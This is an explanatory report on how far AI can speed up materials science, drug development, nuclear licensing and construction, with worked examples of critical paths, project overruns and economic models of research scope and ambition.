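Materials scientists adopted automated laboratories early. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) reviews examples such as a mobile robot that does a researcher's tasks in a chemistry laboratory, and a system called CAMEO that searches for new inorganic materials. CAMEO selects the experiments that should give the most information about how a material's composition affects its structure and properties, which reduces the number of experiments needed if it selects well.

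Agents can also run the simulations that researchers use to screen materials before making any. *AutoDFT* (2026) tested agents on calculations of how electrons behave in a material. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agents completed 76.5% of tasks when they set up a calculation and let it run, and 85.3% when they monitored it and repaired errors. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, monitoring and repair raised the completion rate from 76.5% to 91.2%. Monitoring also lowered the cost per completed task, because the agents could stop hopeless calculations early. Completing a calculation doesn't guarantee that the real material will behave as predicted, so a laboratory still has to make and test it.

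Researchers have published few measurements of how much sooner such tools deliver a finished material or aircraft part. For about six months, a paper by an economics student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) seemed to help fill that gap. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) described a large American company that had given its materials scientists an AI design tool in randomly chosen waves. Comparing scientists who had the tool with those still waiting for it would have shown the tool's effect. The paper reported large gains in new materials, patents and product prototypes.

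This was the evidence economists lacked, from a real company, with results that went beyond the first step of research. Two of MIT's best-known economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the paper. Futurism's *More than just embarrassing* notes that *The Wall Street Journal*, *Nature* and *The Atlantic* all covered it.

A computer scientist from outside MIT raised doubts about the work, according to Digital Watch's *Integrity concerns prompt MIT to reject AI innovation study*. Acemoglu and Autor took their concerns to the university, which began a confidential review in February 2025. That May, MIT declared in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. By then the student had left MIT. Privacy law prevented the university from publishing the outcome of its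 review.

The paper's numbers therefore can't count as evidence, and neither can any forecast that relies on them. The paper spread widely before MIT disavowed it, so articles and reports from that period may still repeat its findings. The disavowal leaves the question of whether AI helps materials scientists about as open as it was before the paper appeared.

### Drug development

Drug developers keep better records than most engineers, because regulators require a series of trials and companies announce many of the results. AI most clearly saves time before those trials begin. Companies usually take four to six years to discover a new small-molecule drug, according to the longevity website liveforever.club. Shroff (2026) reports that some AI-designed candidates have reached human trials in under 18 months.

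These figures imply a saving of two and a half to four and a half years, but they compare some of the fastest AI projects with typical conventional ones, and companies may start counting at different points. A project that begins with a well-understood protein will move faster than one that first has to find out which protein causes the disease.

Cutting discovery from between four and six years to 18 months would shorten the whole process by only 17% to 27%, because trials and review take another 10.5 years on average. The total would fall from between 14.5 and 16.5 years to 12 years.

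AI could still make clinical trials more productive by supplying better drug candidates. The main early evidence comes from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), which examined the drug pipelines of companies built around AI. Their candidates succeeded in 80% to 90% of phase I safety trials, compared with a historical average that Shroff puts at about 50%. In phase II, the first real test of whether a drug works, about 40% succeeded, in line with the historical average. The sample was small, so the true phase II rate could be noticeably higher or lower.

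These results make sense. AI models can learn from existing data which molecules dissolve well, reach the right part of the body and avoid known kinds of toxicity. But Phase II usually also tests an idea about the disease. A molecule can block its target protein as intended and still fail because blocking that protein does not help patients.

If both success rates hold, about 34 of every 100 AI-discovered candidates entering trials would get through phase II, compared with 20 at the historical rates. That would be a 70% increase, though each trial would take just as long. However, companies built around AI may test different kinds of candidates from other drug companies, or abandon them more or less readily, so AI may not account for the whole difference.

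Some candidates still fail on safety. IntuitionLabs reports that the drug company Schrödinger stopped work on SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths. According to a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper that IntuitionLabs quotes, on trials of the AI-discovered drug rentosertib, AI-discovered drugs had failed in phase II about as often as others, and none had yet got through phase III.

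Better prediction of which drugs work in people could save more time than faster discovery. Suppose a company tests candidates for one disease one at a time, and all of them pass phase I. At a 40% success rate in phase II, it would need an average of 2.5 candidates to get one success. Phases I and II together take about six years per candidate, so the search would take about 15 years. An 80% success rate would halve the number of candidates and save more than seven years, even if trials were no shorter than they are now. Phase II results so far show no sign of such an improvement.

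## Construction, supply and approval

After a design passes its tests, its owner still has to get it approved, order the parts and build it. For a power station or a railway, these steps can take longer than all the research and design before them.

A project's critical path, its longest chain of dependent steps, limits how much time faster research can save. In an imaginary project to build a new type of power plant, the stages run strictly in sequence. The last is commissioning, which means testing the finished plant and bringing it up to full power.

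| Stage | As planned | Research and design twice as fast | Research and design instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 3 years | 1.5 years | 0 |
| Design | 2 years | 1 year | 0 |
| Approval | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| Construction | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| Commissioning | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Total | 13 years | 10.5 years | 8 years |

Even if research and design took no time, the plant would still take eight years, so speeding up those two stages can make the project at most about 1.6 times as fast.

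Speeding up work outside the critical path saves no time. Suppose the plant's turbine takes three years to make, and the builders order it when construction starts but need it only at the end, five years later. A faster turbine factory would not bring the opening date forward. But if the factory had so many orders that the turbine took six years to arrive, the turbine would join the critical path and delay the opening by a year. AI that helped many companies design power stations at once could lengthen the queues for turbines.

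Owners can also shorten a project by overlapping its steps. TerraPower, which is building a new type of reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, started the non-nuclear construction before US regulators had approved the reactor (Tan, 2026, *Feds greenlight TerraPower nuclear construction in southwest Wyoming*).

### What the Manhattan Project cost

Most of the money for the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, went on factories, although people usually tell its story as one about physicists. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) breaks down the $1.89 billion that the programme had spent by the end of 1945.

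| Item | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (mainly uranium enrichment) | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium production) | 21% |
| Raw materials, such as uranium and graphite | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (bomb design) | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Government overhead and heavy water | 3% |

Wellerstein calculates that the plants that made uranium and plutonium took about 80% of the Manhattan Project's money and Los Alamos only 4%. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". Similarly, Wellerstein argues that Germany's physicists were not very far behind in theory, but its government never came close to an industrial programme.

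In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, published in The Korea Times, Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, uses these figures to dispute the more dramatic forecasts for AI. He argues that the United States gathered some of the world's best minds at Los Alamos and still needed vast plants to use their ideas.

The figures show that even a brilliant design is worth little without the means to produce it. They are less informative about speed, because they are shares of cost, not time. Los Alamos and the plants worked in parallel, and a bomb needed both a design and its uranium or plutonium. If the plants had needed three years and the designers two, an instant design would have saved no time. But if the designers had needed four years, design would have set the date, even though Los Alamos had only 4% of the budget.

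The other 80% also paid for a good deal of thinking, because engineers had to work out how to enrich uranium on an industrial scale. A cheaper method would have reduced the largest cost in the budget.

### The record of large projects

Bent Flyvbjerg, an economic geographer, has built a database of how more than 16,000 large projects turned out. In the book *How Big Things Get Done*, he and Gardner report that nearly 48% of them finish on budget, 8.5% finish on budget and on time, and only 0.5% also deliver the benefits their backers expected.

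The size of the overruns depends heavily on the type of project. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares costs for 11,011 projects in 126 countries. It measures each overrun from the final decision to invest, adjusted for inflation.

| Type of project | Average cost overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1% | 2% |
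| Wind power | 12% | 7% |
| Roads | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 39% | 27% |
| Information technology | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 233% | 52% |

The true record may be worse, since organisations that keep good records and share them are probably better managed than most. Nearly half the projects in the cost comparison are in information technology, so the overall averages are a poor guide to any one kind of construction. An overrun is the gap between a forecast and the result, so more honest forecasts would reduce overruns without getting anything built sooner.

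Dishonest or hopeful forecasts are one of the main causes. Flyvbjerg (2014), in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why*, argues that planners are too optimistic and that promoters often deliberately understate costs to win approval. As a result, the projects that look best on paper tend to have the most misleading estimates. He also blames thin early planning, changes of scope, unfamiliar technology and managers who leave partway through. Planners often think of their project as unique, so they learn little from earlier ones.

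AI could help with some of this by comparing a plan with thousands of past projects, or by checking drawings for clashes before construction starts. But a promoter who wants a low estimate can also use AI to produce one.

AI might also lead people to attempt larger projects, which could use up part of the time it saved. Suppose instant research and design cut the imaginary plant's schedule from 13 years to eight, and its owner responded by choosing a bigger and less familiar design. Dams take 45% longer than planned on average, according to preliminary figures that Flyvbjerg cites. If construction of the bigger plant overran by as much, it would take 7.25 years instead of five. The total would rise to 10.25 years, and nearly half of the saving would be lost.

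The effect of size itself on delay is less clear. Flyvbjerg reported in 2014 that nine in ten megaprojects have cost overruns, well above the figure for the broader database. Megaprojects typically cost a billion dollars or more, but they also tend to involve new technology, many organisations and politics. Other very large projects, such as solar farms, can finish on budget.

### Paying for speed

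Builders can finish sooner by adding night shifts, paying overtime and buying from whichever supplier delivers first. Project managers call this "crashing" the schedule. It makes sense only for steps on the critical path. Each additional month saved usually costs more than the one before, because managers use the cheapest methods first.

They can also start building before the design is complete. Suppose an early start saves 12 months, but a later design change would force the builders to tear out work and lose 18 months. If the chance of such a change is 40%, the early start saves 12 − 0.4 × 18 = 4.8 months on average. If the chance is 70%, it adds about half a month on average, and the owner also pays for any demolished work.

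The Sydney Opera House is a classic example of the danger of rushing into construction. Flyvbjerg and Gardner describe how builders later had to dynamite much of what they had put up. The building took almost three times as long as planned and went 1,400% over budget.

The Manhattan Project saved time by funding several routes at once. It built the plutonium works at Hanford and three uranium enrichment plants, each using a different method. Two of the enrichment plants cost about half a billion dollars each. The project also spent $27 million on heavy water in case graphite failed in the reactors, but hardly used it during the war. After the first test explosion, Oppenheimer suggested recasting the uranium from one bomb into several of a more efficient type. General Leslie Groves, the project's head, refused because he wanted the existing bomb ready as soon as possible, according to Wellerstein.

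Delay is also expensive. Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl (2004), in *What Causes Cost Overrun in Transport Infrastructure Projects?*, found that each extra year between the decision to build and completion was associated with a further 4.64 percentage points of cost overrun. For London's $26 billion Crossrail railway, that would be about $1.2 billion a year. Some of this association must exist because troubled projects are both late and expensive, so finishing a year earlier would not necessarily save the full amount.

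Flyvbjerg advises planning slowly and building quickly. He and Gardner praise the architect Frank Gehry, who tests a building as a detailed digital model before construction starts. AI could make that kind of testing much cheaper. In the example above, if better checking lowered the chance of a major design change from 70% to 10%, starting early would save about ten months instead of losing half a month. Doubling the speed of the design stage would save the imaginary plant only a year, so careful checking could be worth nearly as much as faster design.

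### Learning by building

Some problems appear only at full size. Mukunda gives the example of Samuel Langley, who had government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers'. His aircraft fell into the Potomac River in 1903 because a design that had worked in small models failed at full scale.

Manufacturers also learn how to make things cheaply by making many of them. In the 1930s the engineer Theodore Wright noticed that each doubling of aircraft production cut the labour needed for the next aircraft by 20%. This pattern, called Wright's law, has since turned up in many industries:

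cost after n doublings = starting cost × (1 − learning rate)^n

Flyvbjerg and colleagues give solar panels a learning rate of 20% and say that their cost fell by 90% in a decade, while production doubled about every three years. Those numbers don't quite fit together. At that learning rate, the three or so doublings in a decade would only halve the cost, and a 90% fall would take about ten. Research, cheaper materials or faster growth in production must explain the rest.

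Reactors, by contrast, have tended to cost more per unit of power as countries have built more of them. Flyvbjerg and colleagues blame one-off designs, because lessons from one plant may not apply to the next. Reactor designers also get results slowly. If a plant takes five years to build and a year to commission, they wait six years, while a panel maker can try a change within weeks.

An AI could study every record from the first plant, but only once the plant existed. A US rule from October 2026 allows more use of existing records. Companies can now support a commercial licence application with test data from reactors built under government demonstration programmes, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

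### AI in nuclear licensing

By late 2026, AI had sped up the paperwork for new reactors. The US Department of Energy (2026) describes a test in which a tool from the company Everstar converted a reactor's safety analysis into part of a licence application. The tool produced 208 pages in a day, a job that usually takes a team four to six weeks. An expert judged the result accurate and thorough.

Those pages were a single chapter, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), and licensing a plant can involve tens of thousands of pages. Different teams can write different chapters at the same time, so saving a month on one chapter may not bring the whole application forward by a month, though it does save a month's wages.

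Microsoft says the reactor company Aalo Atomics cut its permitting workload by 92%, saving about $80 million a year, according to Thubron's *Microsoft and Nvidia announce AI partnership to fast-track nuclear power plants*. Microsoft sells the software, and a smaller workload does not necessarily mean an earlier permit. A scientist at Idaho National Laboratory was more cautious in Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026), saying that AI gets a document 70% to 90% of the way to completion and an expert then has to examine it.

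The Department of Energy also cites a study estimating that AI could cut the time needed for both drafting and regulatory review by as much as half. Halving the imaginary plant's two-year approval would shorten the project from 13 years to 12.

Reviews have already become faster, mainly for reasons other than AI. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed TerraPower's application in 18 months instead of the planned 27. Tan attributes this to a 2024 law meant to speed up the agency. TerraPower credits a complete application, quick answers to questions, NRC staff, Congress and presidential orders, in a statement republished by Shanahan (2026) in *NRC Approves the Natrium(R) Reactor Construction Permit*. The statement does not mention AI, although Gates said in October that the company uses AI to check designs and prepare permit documents.

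The statement also describes more than four years of work with NRC staff before the agency issued the permit in March 2026. Construction should end in February 2031, and Power Magazine's *A Historic First* notes that TerraPower will then need a separate operating licence, based on the plant as built. The nine months saved in review are about a tenth of the time from application to the end of construction.

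In September the NRC approved construction of a small BWRX-300 reactor at Clinch River, Tennessee, after a review that took 14 months, according to the NRC (2026). World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026) reports that this was the first US construction permit for the design.

Changing the order of approval steps may save more time than AI does. Public hearings on disputed applications to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used to start after its technical review and often lasted years. Under a rule described in The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026), hearings will run alongside the review and finish within six, 12 or 18 months, depending on complexity. The NRC's top lawyer expects them to end no later than the review, so they would no longer add to the total approval time.

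Reviewers could become the next bottleneck. FedScoop reports that the NRC is losing staff faster than usual and that the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs. An NRC commissioner told Congress that interns and fellows were replacing the agency's most experienced people. If AI helps companies submit more applications while fewer experts are available to review them, the applications will arrive sooner but then wait for review. The NRC is also using AI, and its chief AI officer, quoted in FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*, wants to judge the technology by whether reviewers find information faster and inspectors spend less time on administration.

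### Robots and data centres

Automation can speed up physical work, such as the construction of data centres, which house the computers AI runs on. Workers have to drill more than 10,000 precise holes in a data centre's concrete floor to anchor its equipment. Fast Company's *This simple robot could drastically speed up data center construction* describes a robot from the toolmaker DeWalt and August Robotics that drills up to ten times as fast as a person. In a large building, three or four robots can finish in days the drilling that takes workers up to two months.

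The robot's speed is consistent with that claim. It takes 80 seconds to make each small hole, so 10,000 holes would take one robot about nine days of continuous work and four robots a little over two. At its reported accuracy of 99.97%, about three of the 10,000 holes would be wrong.

This job is on the critical path, because the next stage of construction can't start until the holes are finished. Nearly all the time saved should therefore shorten the project. If the whole building took two years, doing this job ten times faster would save almost two months, or only about 8% of the total time.

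*Meta's Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots* (Ticong, 2026) describes other robots, made by Built Robotics, that are helping to build a solar project in Louisiana to serve Meta's Hyperion data centre. About ten of them do more than half of the work of driving steel posts into the ground, at nearly 1,000 posts a day, according to *Robot Konstruksi Otonom, Percepat Pembangunan Infrastruktur Surya Penopang Data Center AI* (2026). The same work would take three to four times as many people by conventional methods.

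Fast Company cites an estimate that American construction is short of more than 500,000 skilled workers, and a survey in which builders named labour shortages as the main cause of delay. Robots could shorten projects that are waiting for workers and let builders run more sites at once. It is unclear how much sooner a complete data centre would open, since it also needs equipment, permits and a grid connection.

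### Designing out the physical work

All these limits depend on the physical steps staying as they are, but a better design can remove some of those steps. Suppose a factory made large sections of the imaginary plant while the owner waited for approval, and workers only had to join them on site. If construction then took 2.5 years instead of five, the project would take 10.5 years, the same as if research and design went twice as fast. If research and design were also instantaneous, it would take 5.5 years.

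An earlier paper, *Four Ways to Scale Up* (Flyvbjerg, 2021), names modular design and speed as the keys to growing a venture successfully. A module, such as a solar panel or a shipping container, is a unit whose parts depend heavily on each other but only weakly on other units. Builders can repeat a module many times, and a fault in one seldom spreads to the rest.

His 2026 study with Budzier and Christodoulou treats solar power, wind power, electricity transmission and pipelines as fully modular. These projects exceeded their budgets by an average of 12%, compared with 54% for all other projects. Extreme overruns were also rarer. In the curves the researchers fitted to the data, modular projects that cost at least four times their budget are about a sixth as common as those that cost at least twice their budget. For other projects, the ratio is about half, which makes it very hard to set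 aside enough money for the worst cases.

The comparison exaggerates the benefit of modules. The researchers classed as modular the four types of project with the smallest average overruns, so that group was bound to look better. Pipelines make up 71% of the modular group. Roads, which the researchers did not class as modular, overran by 15%, almost the same as the 14% for pipelines. The study measures cost, so it doesn't show how much time modules save.

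Developers of small reactors like the one at Clinch River hope to make more of each plant in factories and repeat the same design. These projects will test whether that approach works for nuclear power. The earliest plants may take longer to build, because someone first has to build the factories and prove that the parts work.

AI can also help reduce physical testing. Researchers at the University of Wyoming and Idaho National Laboratory are using a language model to link existing computer models of how heat moves through nuclear fuel, hoping to run fewer slow and expensive experiments. According to Cowboy State Daily, the language model will manage the calculations and catch common errors, while established software will handle the physics.

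AI could also weaken the case for modules by making it easy to design a different plant for every site, but the benefits of repetition would then be lost. The London company All3 is trying to combine custom design with those benefits. Its AI designs a different building for each plot, factories make the components, and four-legged robots assemble them, with people doing what the robots can't. All3 says this could cut building time by up to half and costs by up to 30%, according to *AI is moving onto the construction site* (The Infinite Loop by Nebius). An early commercial test, a block of small homes in Koblenz, Germany, is due to start in early 2027.

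## Whether cheaper research leads to larger projects in theory

When AI makes research cheaper, a team can finish the same study sooner, start more studies or put more into each one. Several recent models predict how people will respond, and their predictions differ mainly because of different assumptions about which work AI speeds up and what else researchers could do with their time. The numbers in most of the examples below are invented to show how each argument works and are not forecasts of the size of any effect.

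### The argument for wider studies

Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, models a research team deciding how wide to make a study. A wider study might add a dataset, test more versions of an analysis or include a longer appendix. Leaving out the costs of writing and of coordinating the authors, the team's net gain is

U = B × log(1 + x) − c × x − j × x² ÷ (2n)

Here x is the study's scope. B reflects how much the authors' expertise adds to the study's value, and the logarithm means that each addition to scope is worth less than the one before. Routine work, such as coding and cleaning data, costs c per unit of scope, and better AI lowers this cost. The last term is the cost of human judgement, which depends on j and is shared among n authors. Doubling the scope quadruples this cost, which makes sense if people have to check each new result against all the others.

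The team should keep widening the study until one more unit of scope costs as much as it adds:

B ÷ (1 + x) = c + j × x ÷ n

Suppose B is 12, j is 1 and the study has one author.

| Execution cost (c) | Best scope (x) | Total cost of execution | Total cost of judgement | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.61 | 4.82 | 1.29 | 5.39 |
| 1 | 2.46 | 2.46 | 3.04 | 9.41 |
| 0 | 3.00 | 0 | 4.50 | 12.14 |

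Even if execution were free, the study would be only 87% wider. The team would stop at a scope of 3, where another unit would add 3 in value and cost 3 in judgement. Without judgement costs, the best scope would rise from 3 to 11 as c fell from 3 to 1, and it would have no limit if execution were free.

The team also gains less from widening the study than from saving on routine work. If it kept its original scope of 1.61, free execution would raise its net gain by 4.82. Expanding the scope to 3.00 would add only another 1.93, so a team with a deadline might keep the study small and finish early.

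A second author would halve the cost of judgement at any scope. Even if that author added nothing to B, the best scope with free execution would rise to 4.42. Coordination costs might cancel the benefit, but Fourie shows that a wider study makes a larger team more attractive. Castellacci and colleagues expect smaller teams, which is compatible with Fourie's result if AI reduces the number of people a given study needs but also leads teams to attempt wider studies.

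Research assistants could gain or lose work for the same reason. Their total hours equal the hours per unit of scope times the scope, so the total rises only if scope grows by a larger factor than the hours per unit fall. If c in the example is measured in assistants' hours, a fall from 8 to 5 raises the best scope from 0.42 to 1.00 and total hours from 3.4 to 5.0. A fall from 3 to 1 reduces total hours from 4.8 to 2.5.

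AI that only polishes finished text gives a team no reason to widen a study if it saves the same amount of work whatever the study's scope. This distinction between help with writing and help with research fits Fourie's data on economics papers. Saving work on writing can still make a marginal project worth doing, which increases the number of projects completed. The distinction doesn't hold when authors work out their argument as they write, because help with writing then affects the research itself.

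### The argument for less thorough studies

Fourie's team compares its project with an alternative of fixed value. For most researchers, the alternative is another project, which AI also makes cheaper. Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026) build their model in *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology in science* around this opportunity cost of time, the value of what a researcher could be doing instead. They adapt the model from a theory of how animals forage, in which an animal should leave a berry bush sooner if the next bush is closer, even if some berries remain.

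In their model, a project begins with a discovery phase, in which the researcher tests an idea and learns how valuable it could be. The researcher then drops the project or develops it. Development consists of required work, such as making figures and submitting the paper, followed by discretionary work, such as further experiments and deeper analysis. Thoroughness is the share of a project's potential value that the researcher obtains. Each month of discretionary work increases thoroughness by less than the month before.

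Suppose that all projects are equally valuable and need no required work. Discovery takes s months, development takes t months, and thoroughness is t ÷ (1 + t). Then

value per month = [t ÷ (1 + t)] ÷ (s + t)

The researcher should move on when another month of development would add less than an average month of research produces. That point comes when t² = s, so the best development time, t, is the square root of the discovery time, s.

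| | Slow discovery | Fast discovery, same development time | Fast discovery, best development time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 4 months | 1 month | 1 month |
| Development | 2 months | 2 months | 1 month |
| Thoroughness | 67% | 67% | 50% |
| Projects per year | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Value per year | 1.33 | 2.67 | 3.00 |

When discovery is faster, the researcher completes three times as many projects but makes each one less thorough. Duede and colleagues call this doing "more, less well". Total value still more than doubles, so their argument doesn't imply that science would produce less overall.

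The incentive to cut corners is also fairly weak in this example. A researcher who kept spending two months on development would produce only 11% less value than the maximum. Professional pride or a journal's high standards could easily outweigh that difference.

Shortening the required work also makes each project less thorough, but it makes more projects worth publishing. An ecologist who has spent a year collecting data may now publish a modest result that would once have gone unpublished. When AI speeds up discovery, researchers instead become choosier, because they can replace a mediocre project quickly. A chemist who can screen compounds in a day has little reason to persist with a weak one.

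Duede and colleagues find an important exception, which is that projects become more thorough if AI speeds up the discretionary work itself. Suppose discovery still takes four months, but each month of development now achieves what four months did before. The best development time falls from two months to one, yet thoroughness rises from 67% to 80%, and the researcher finishes 2.4 projects a year instead of two.

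If AI made every stage four times faster, the researcher would complete four times as many projects. Thoroughness would stay at 67%, because the researcher would have no reason to divide the time differently. The warning therefore applies when AI speeds up finding and packaging results more than deepening them.

Duede and colleagues assume that AI makes no additional errors and costs almost nothing, to separate the effects of saving time from those of a flawed tool. They also assume that time is the only scarce resource and that institutions don't change. If equipment or materials are scarce too, a researcher waiting for telescope time or a batch of cells might develop the current project more fully because the next one can't start yet.

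The extra datasets and checks that AI makes cheaper in Fourie's model are much like the discretionary work in Duede and colleagues' exception. The remaining difference between the two models is the rising value of time. Suppose the judgement cost in Fourie's model consists of the author's time, and AI makes that time more valuable by speeding up other projects. If its value doubled, the best scope with free execution would be 2.00 instead of 3.00. If its value rose to about 2.9 times its original level, the best scope would be 1.61, the same as before AI.

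### Whether researchers would aim further

A wider study can still have a modest goal. The simplest argument for greater ambition is that lower costs make unlikely ideas worth trying, as *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) suggests. If success would be worth $10 million, a $2 million attempt makes sense only if its chance of success is above 20%. If AI cut the cost to $200,000, any chance above 2% would be enough.

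But a researcher with limited time must also compare that risky project with safer ones. If AI made both kinds ten times faster, whichever produced more value per month before would still produce more. Faster research therefore makes more risky projects worth doing if people and money are available, but researchers will switch to them from safer work only if AI speeds up the risky projects more.

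Gans (2025), in *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, studies how far scientists go beyond what is known when AI can reliably fill gaps between known results. If researchers have tested a drug at 10 mg and 50 mg, AI might predict its effect at 30 mg but not at 100 mg. Gans models questions as points on a line, where nearby questions tend to have similar answers and uncertainty grows with distance from a known answer.

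Scientists in this model choose a distance d beyond the existing frontier. Their reward depends on how much the new result helps the people who use research. Those people act on an answer only if its uncertainty is below a limit, q. Without AI, the value of a successful discovery is

d − d² ÷ (6q)

for distances up to 3q, where the value peaks at 1.5q. The subtracted part reflects people's uncertainty about the questions between the old frontier and the new result.

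Now suppose those people have an AI that perfectly answers every question between two known results, as long as the results are close enough together. Within that range, the subtracted part disappears and a discovery is worth its full distance, d. If q is 10 and research costs almost nothing, scientists make these choices.

| AI's range | Distance the scientist chooses | Value of the discovery |
|---|---|---|
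| 10 | 30 | 15 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 |

A range of 10 is too short to affect the scientist's choice. With a range of 20, the scientist aims for a nearer result than they would without AI, because people can then use AI for everything in between. Gans calls this "working to the AI". Only an AI with a range above 30 leads to more ambitious research. In this model, AI with a moderate range favours incremental work. Gans still regards the change as efficient, since the discovery's value rises from 15 to 20.

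Moderate AI makes scientists retreat to nearer questions only when research is fairly cheap. When research is expensive, they already choose nearer questions, and AI either leaves their choice unchanged or encourages them to choose more distant ones. If AI also lowers the cost of research, it could create the conditions for this retreat.

AI might also lead scientists to fill gaps in existing knowledge rather than look for something entirely new. When two known results are slightly too far apart for AI to connect, one discovery near the middle can make AI reliable across the whole gap.

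Gans's threshold applies to AI that helps people use research, as when a doctor chooses a dose. Another version of the paper also considers AI that helps scientists do the research. This AI lowers the cost of working within established fields, so it encourages scientists to consolidate what they know.

Both versions assume that AI mainly fills gaps between existing results. That assumption fits AlphaFold better than it fits general-purpose models that prove new theorems. In *Genius on Demand*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) examine the effects of having "AI geniuses" available alongside human ones. In the short run, human geniuses specialise in the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where their advantage over AI is greatest. People would then take on more ambitious questions even if most research, including AI's, stayed close to what is known.

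More ambitious research need not bring faster progress. Gans's companion paper, *Growth in AI Knowledge*, finds that AI with a modest range encourages incremental research, which can raise economic growth when ideas are getting harder to find. AI with a long range encourages exploration but leaves known results further apart, which can slow growth.

### Distant ideas and faster rivals

Another reason for companies to avoid ambitious projects is that a rival may soon replace whatever they invent. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that innovate by combining existing ideas. For example, scientists used existing algorithms to correct blurred images from the Hubble Space Telescope, and doctors later adopted those algorithms for early medical screening. In the model, combinations of very different ideas succeed less often but bring larger gains when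 they do.

AI makes distant combinations relatively easier. In the paper's main simulation, moving one unit further away lowers the rate of success by 63% without AI, but by only 32% when AI does 80% of research tasks. If nothing else changed, firms would try more distant combinations.

However, their rivals have AI too. A successful firm has a monopoly until the next innovation replaces its product, so the value of that monopoly is

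annual profit ÷ (interest rate + yearly rate of replacement)

At an interest rate of 5%, a monopoly that lasts an average of 20 years before being replaced is worth ten years of profit. If it lasts an average of two years, it is worth less than two years of profit.

This loss affects every kind of innovation. Bazzichi and colleagues assume that a radical success opens up more opportunities for other firms and so attracts more rivals, which means the loss discourages distant combinations in particular. Extra rivals also reduce the value of the monopoly more when innovation is already fast. Doubling the rate of replacement cuts that value by a third in the 20-year case, but by almost half in the two-year case.

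Their main result is that increasing automation can first encourage distant combinations and then discourage them. In the main simulation, firms choose the most distant combinations when AI does about 80% of research tasks. In another simulation, where distant successes open up more opportunities and new firms enter more easily, they do so when AI does about 25%. This turning point depends too much on the numbers chosen for the simulation to serve as a forecast for any real industry.

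Progress can keep accelerating after firms become less ambitious, because smaller innovations arrive more often. In the main simulation, it accelerates throughout. In the other simulation, growth in knowledge peaks when AI does about 70% of research tasks, then slows because the higher frequency of discoveries no longer makes up for their smaller size.

The decline in ambition depends on the assumption that radical innovations open up more opportunities for rivals than incremental ones do. If both opened up equal opportunities, more automation would always lead firms to choose more distant combinations. Economists could test the assumption by checking whether radical products lose their market sooner than incremental ones, and whether AI widens the difference.

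Bazzichi and colleagues also find that firms tend to be less ambitious than would be best for society, because they ignore the benefits of later discoveries that build on their own. The result holds whenever a single innovation increases the economy's knowledge by less than about 172%, which surely covers almost every real innovation. They compare long-run outcomes, holding the number of research firms and the level of automation fixed.

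### What would decide between the models

These models differ more over which incentives AI will change than over how people respond to incentives. Measuring how long each stage of research takes, before and after AI, would settle part of that difference. The gains that Kusumegi and colleagues measured up to 2024 came mostly from faster writing. In Duede and colleagues' model, faster writing should lead researchers to publish more papers, including more marginal ones, and to do less work on each beyond what publication requires.

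More recent agents also write code and run extra analyses, which should make studies broader. But the overall effect will vary between fields. *AI in Science*, by Agrawal and colleagues, describes design tools that find promising molecules. If these tools find molecules much faster than laboratories can study them, biologists may become choosier about which ones to develop and do less follow-up on each. In computational fields, where agents can also do the follow-up, researchers could become less selective and follow up more on each idea.

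Another open question is how quickly the need for judgement grows with a project's scope. Fourie assumes that it grows with the square of scope. If it grew only in proportion to scope, at a cost of 1 per unit, the best scope in the earlier example would rise 5.5-fold, from 2 to 11, as execution cost fell from 3 to zero. Under Fourie's assumption, it less than doubles. Liang's model of human effort is closer to the more optimistic case.

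AI could also take over some of the judgement. In Fourie's original example, if execution were free and AI cut the cost of judgement by 90%, the best scope would rise from 3.0 to 10.5. Researchers could estimate the cost of judgement by recording the time they spend choosing and checking analyses in projects of different sizes.

Other scientists' ability to judge the finished work matters too. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models readers who can ignore a paper, check it or trust it without checking. If using a correct result is worth 1, using a wrong one does damage of 2 and checking a paper takes effort worth 0.1, readers check authors whose papers have a 10% to 95% chance of being right. They ignore authors below that range and trust those above it. If a large increase in papers raises the effort of checking to 0.6, readers check only authors between 60% and 70%.

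Kuhle doesn't model how thorough each paper is, but authors whom readers ignore or trust automatically would gain little from making one study more careful and could gain from publishing more. Kuhle cites an experiment in which 23% of referees recommended rejecting a paper when it listed only its Nobel prize-winning author, compared with 65% when it listed only a junior co-author. If AI reduces the effort of checking papers by a larger proportion than the effort of writing them, the effect reverses and readers check a wider range of authors.

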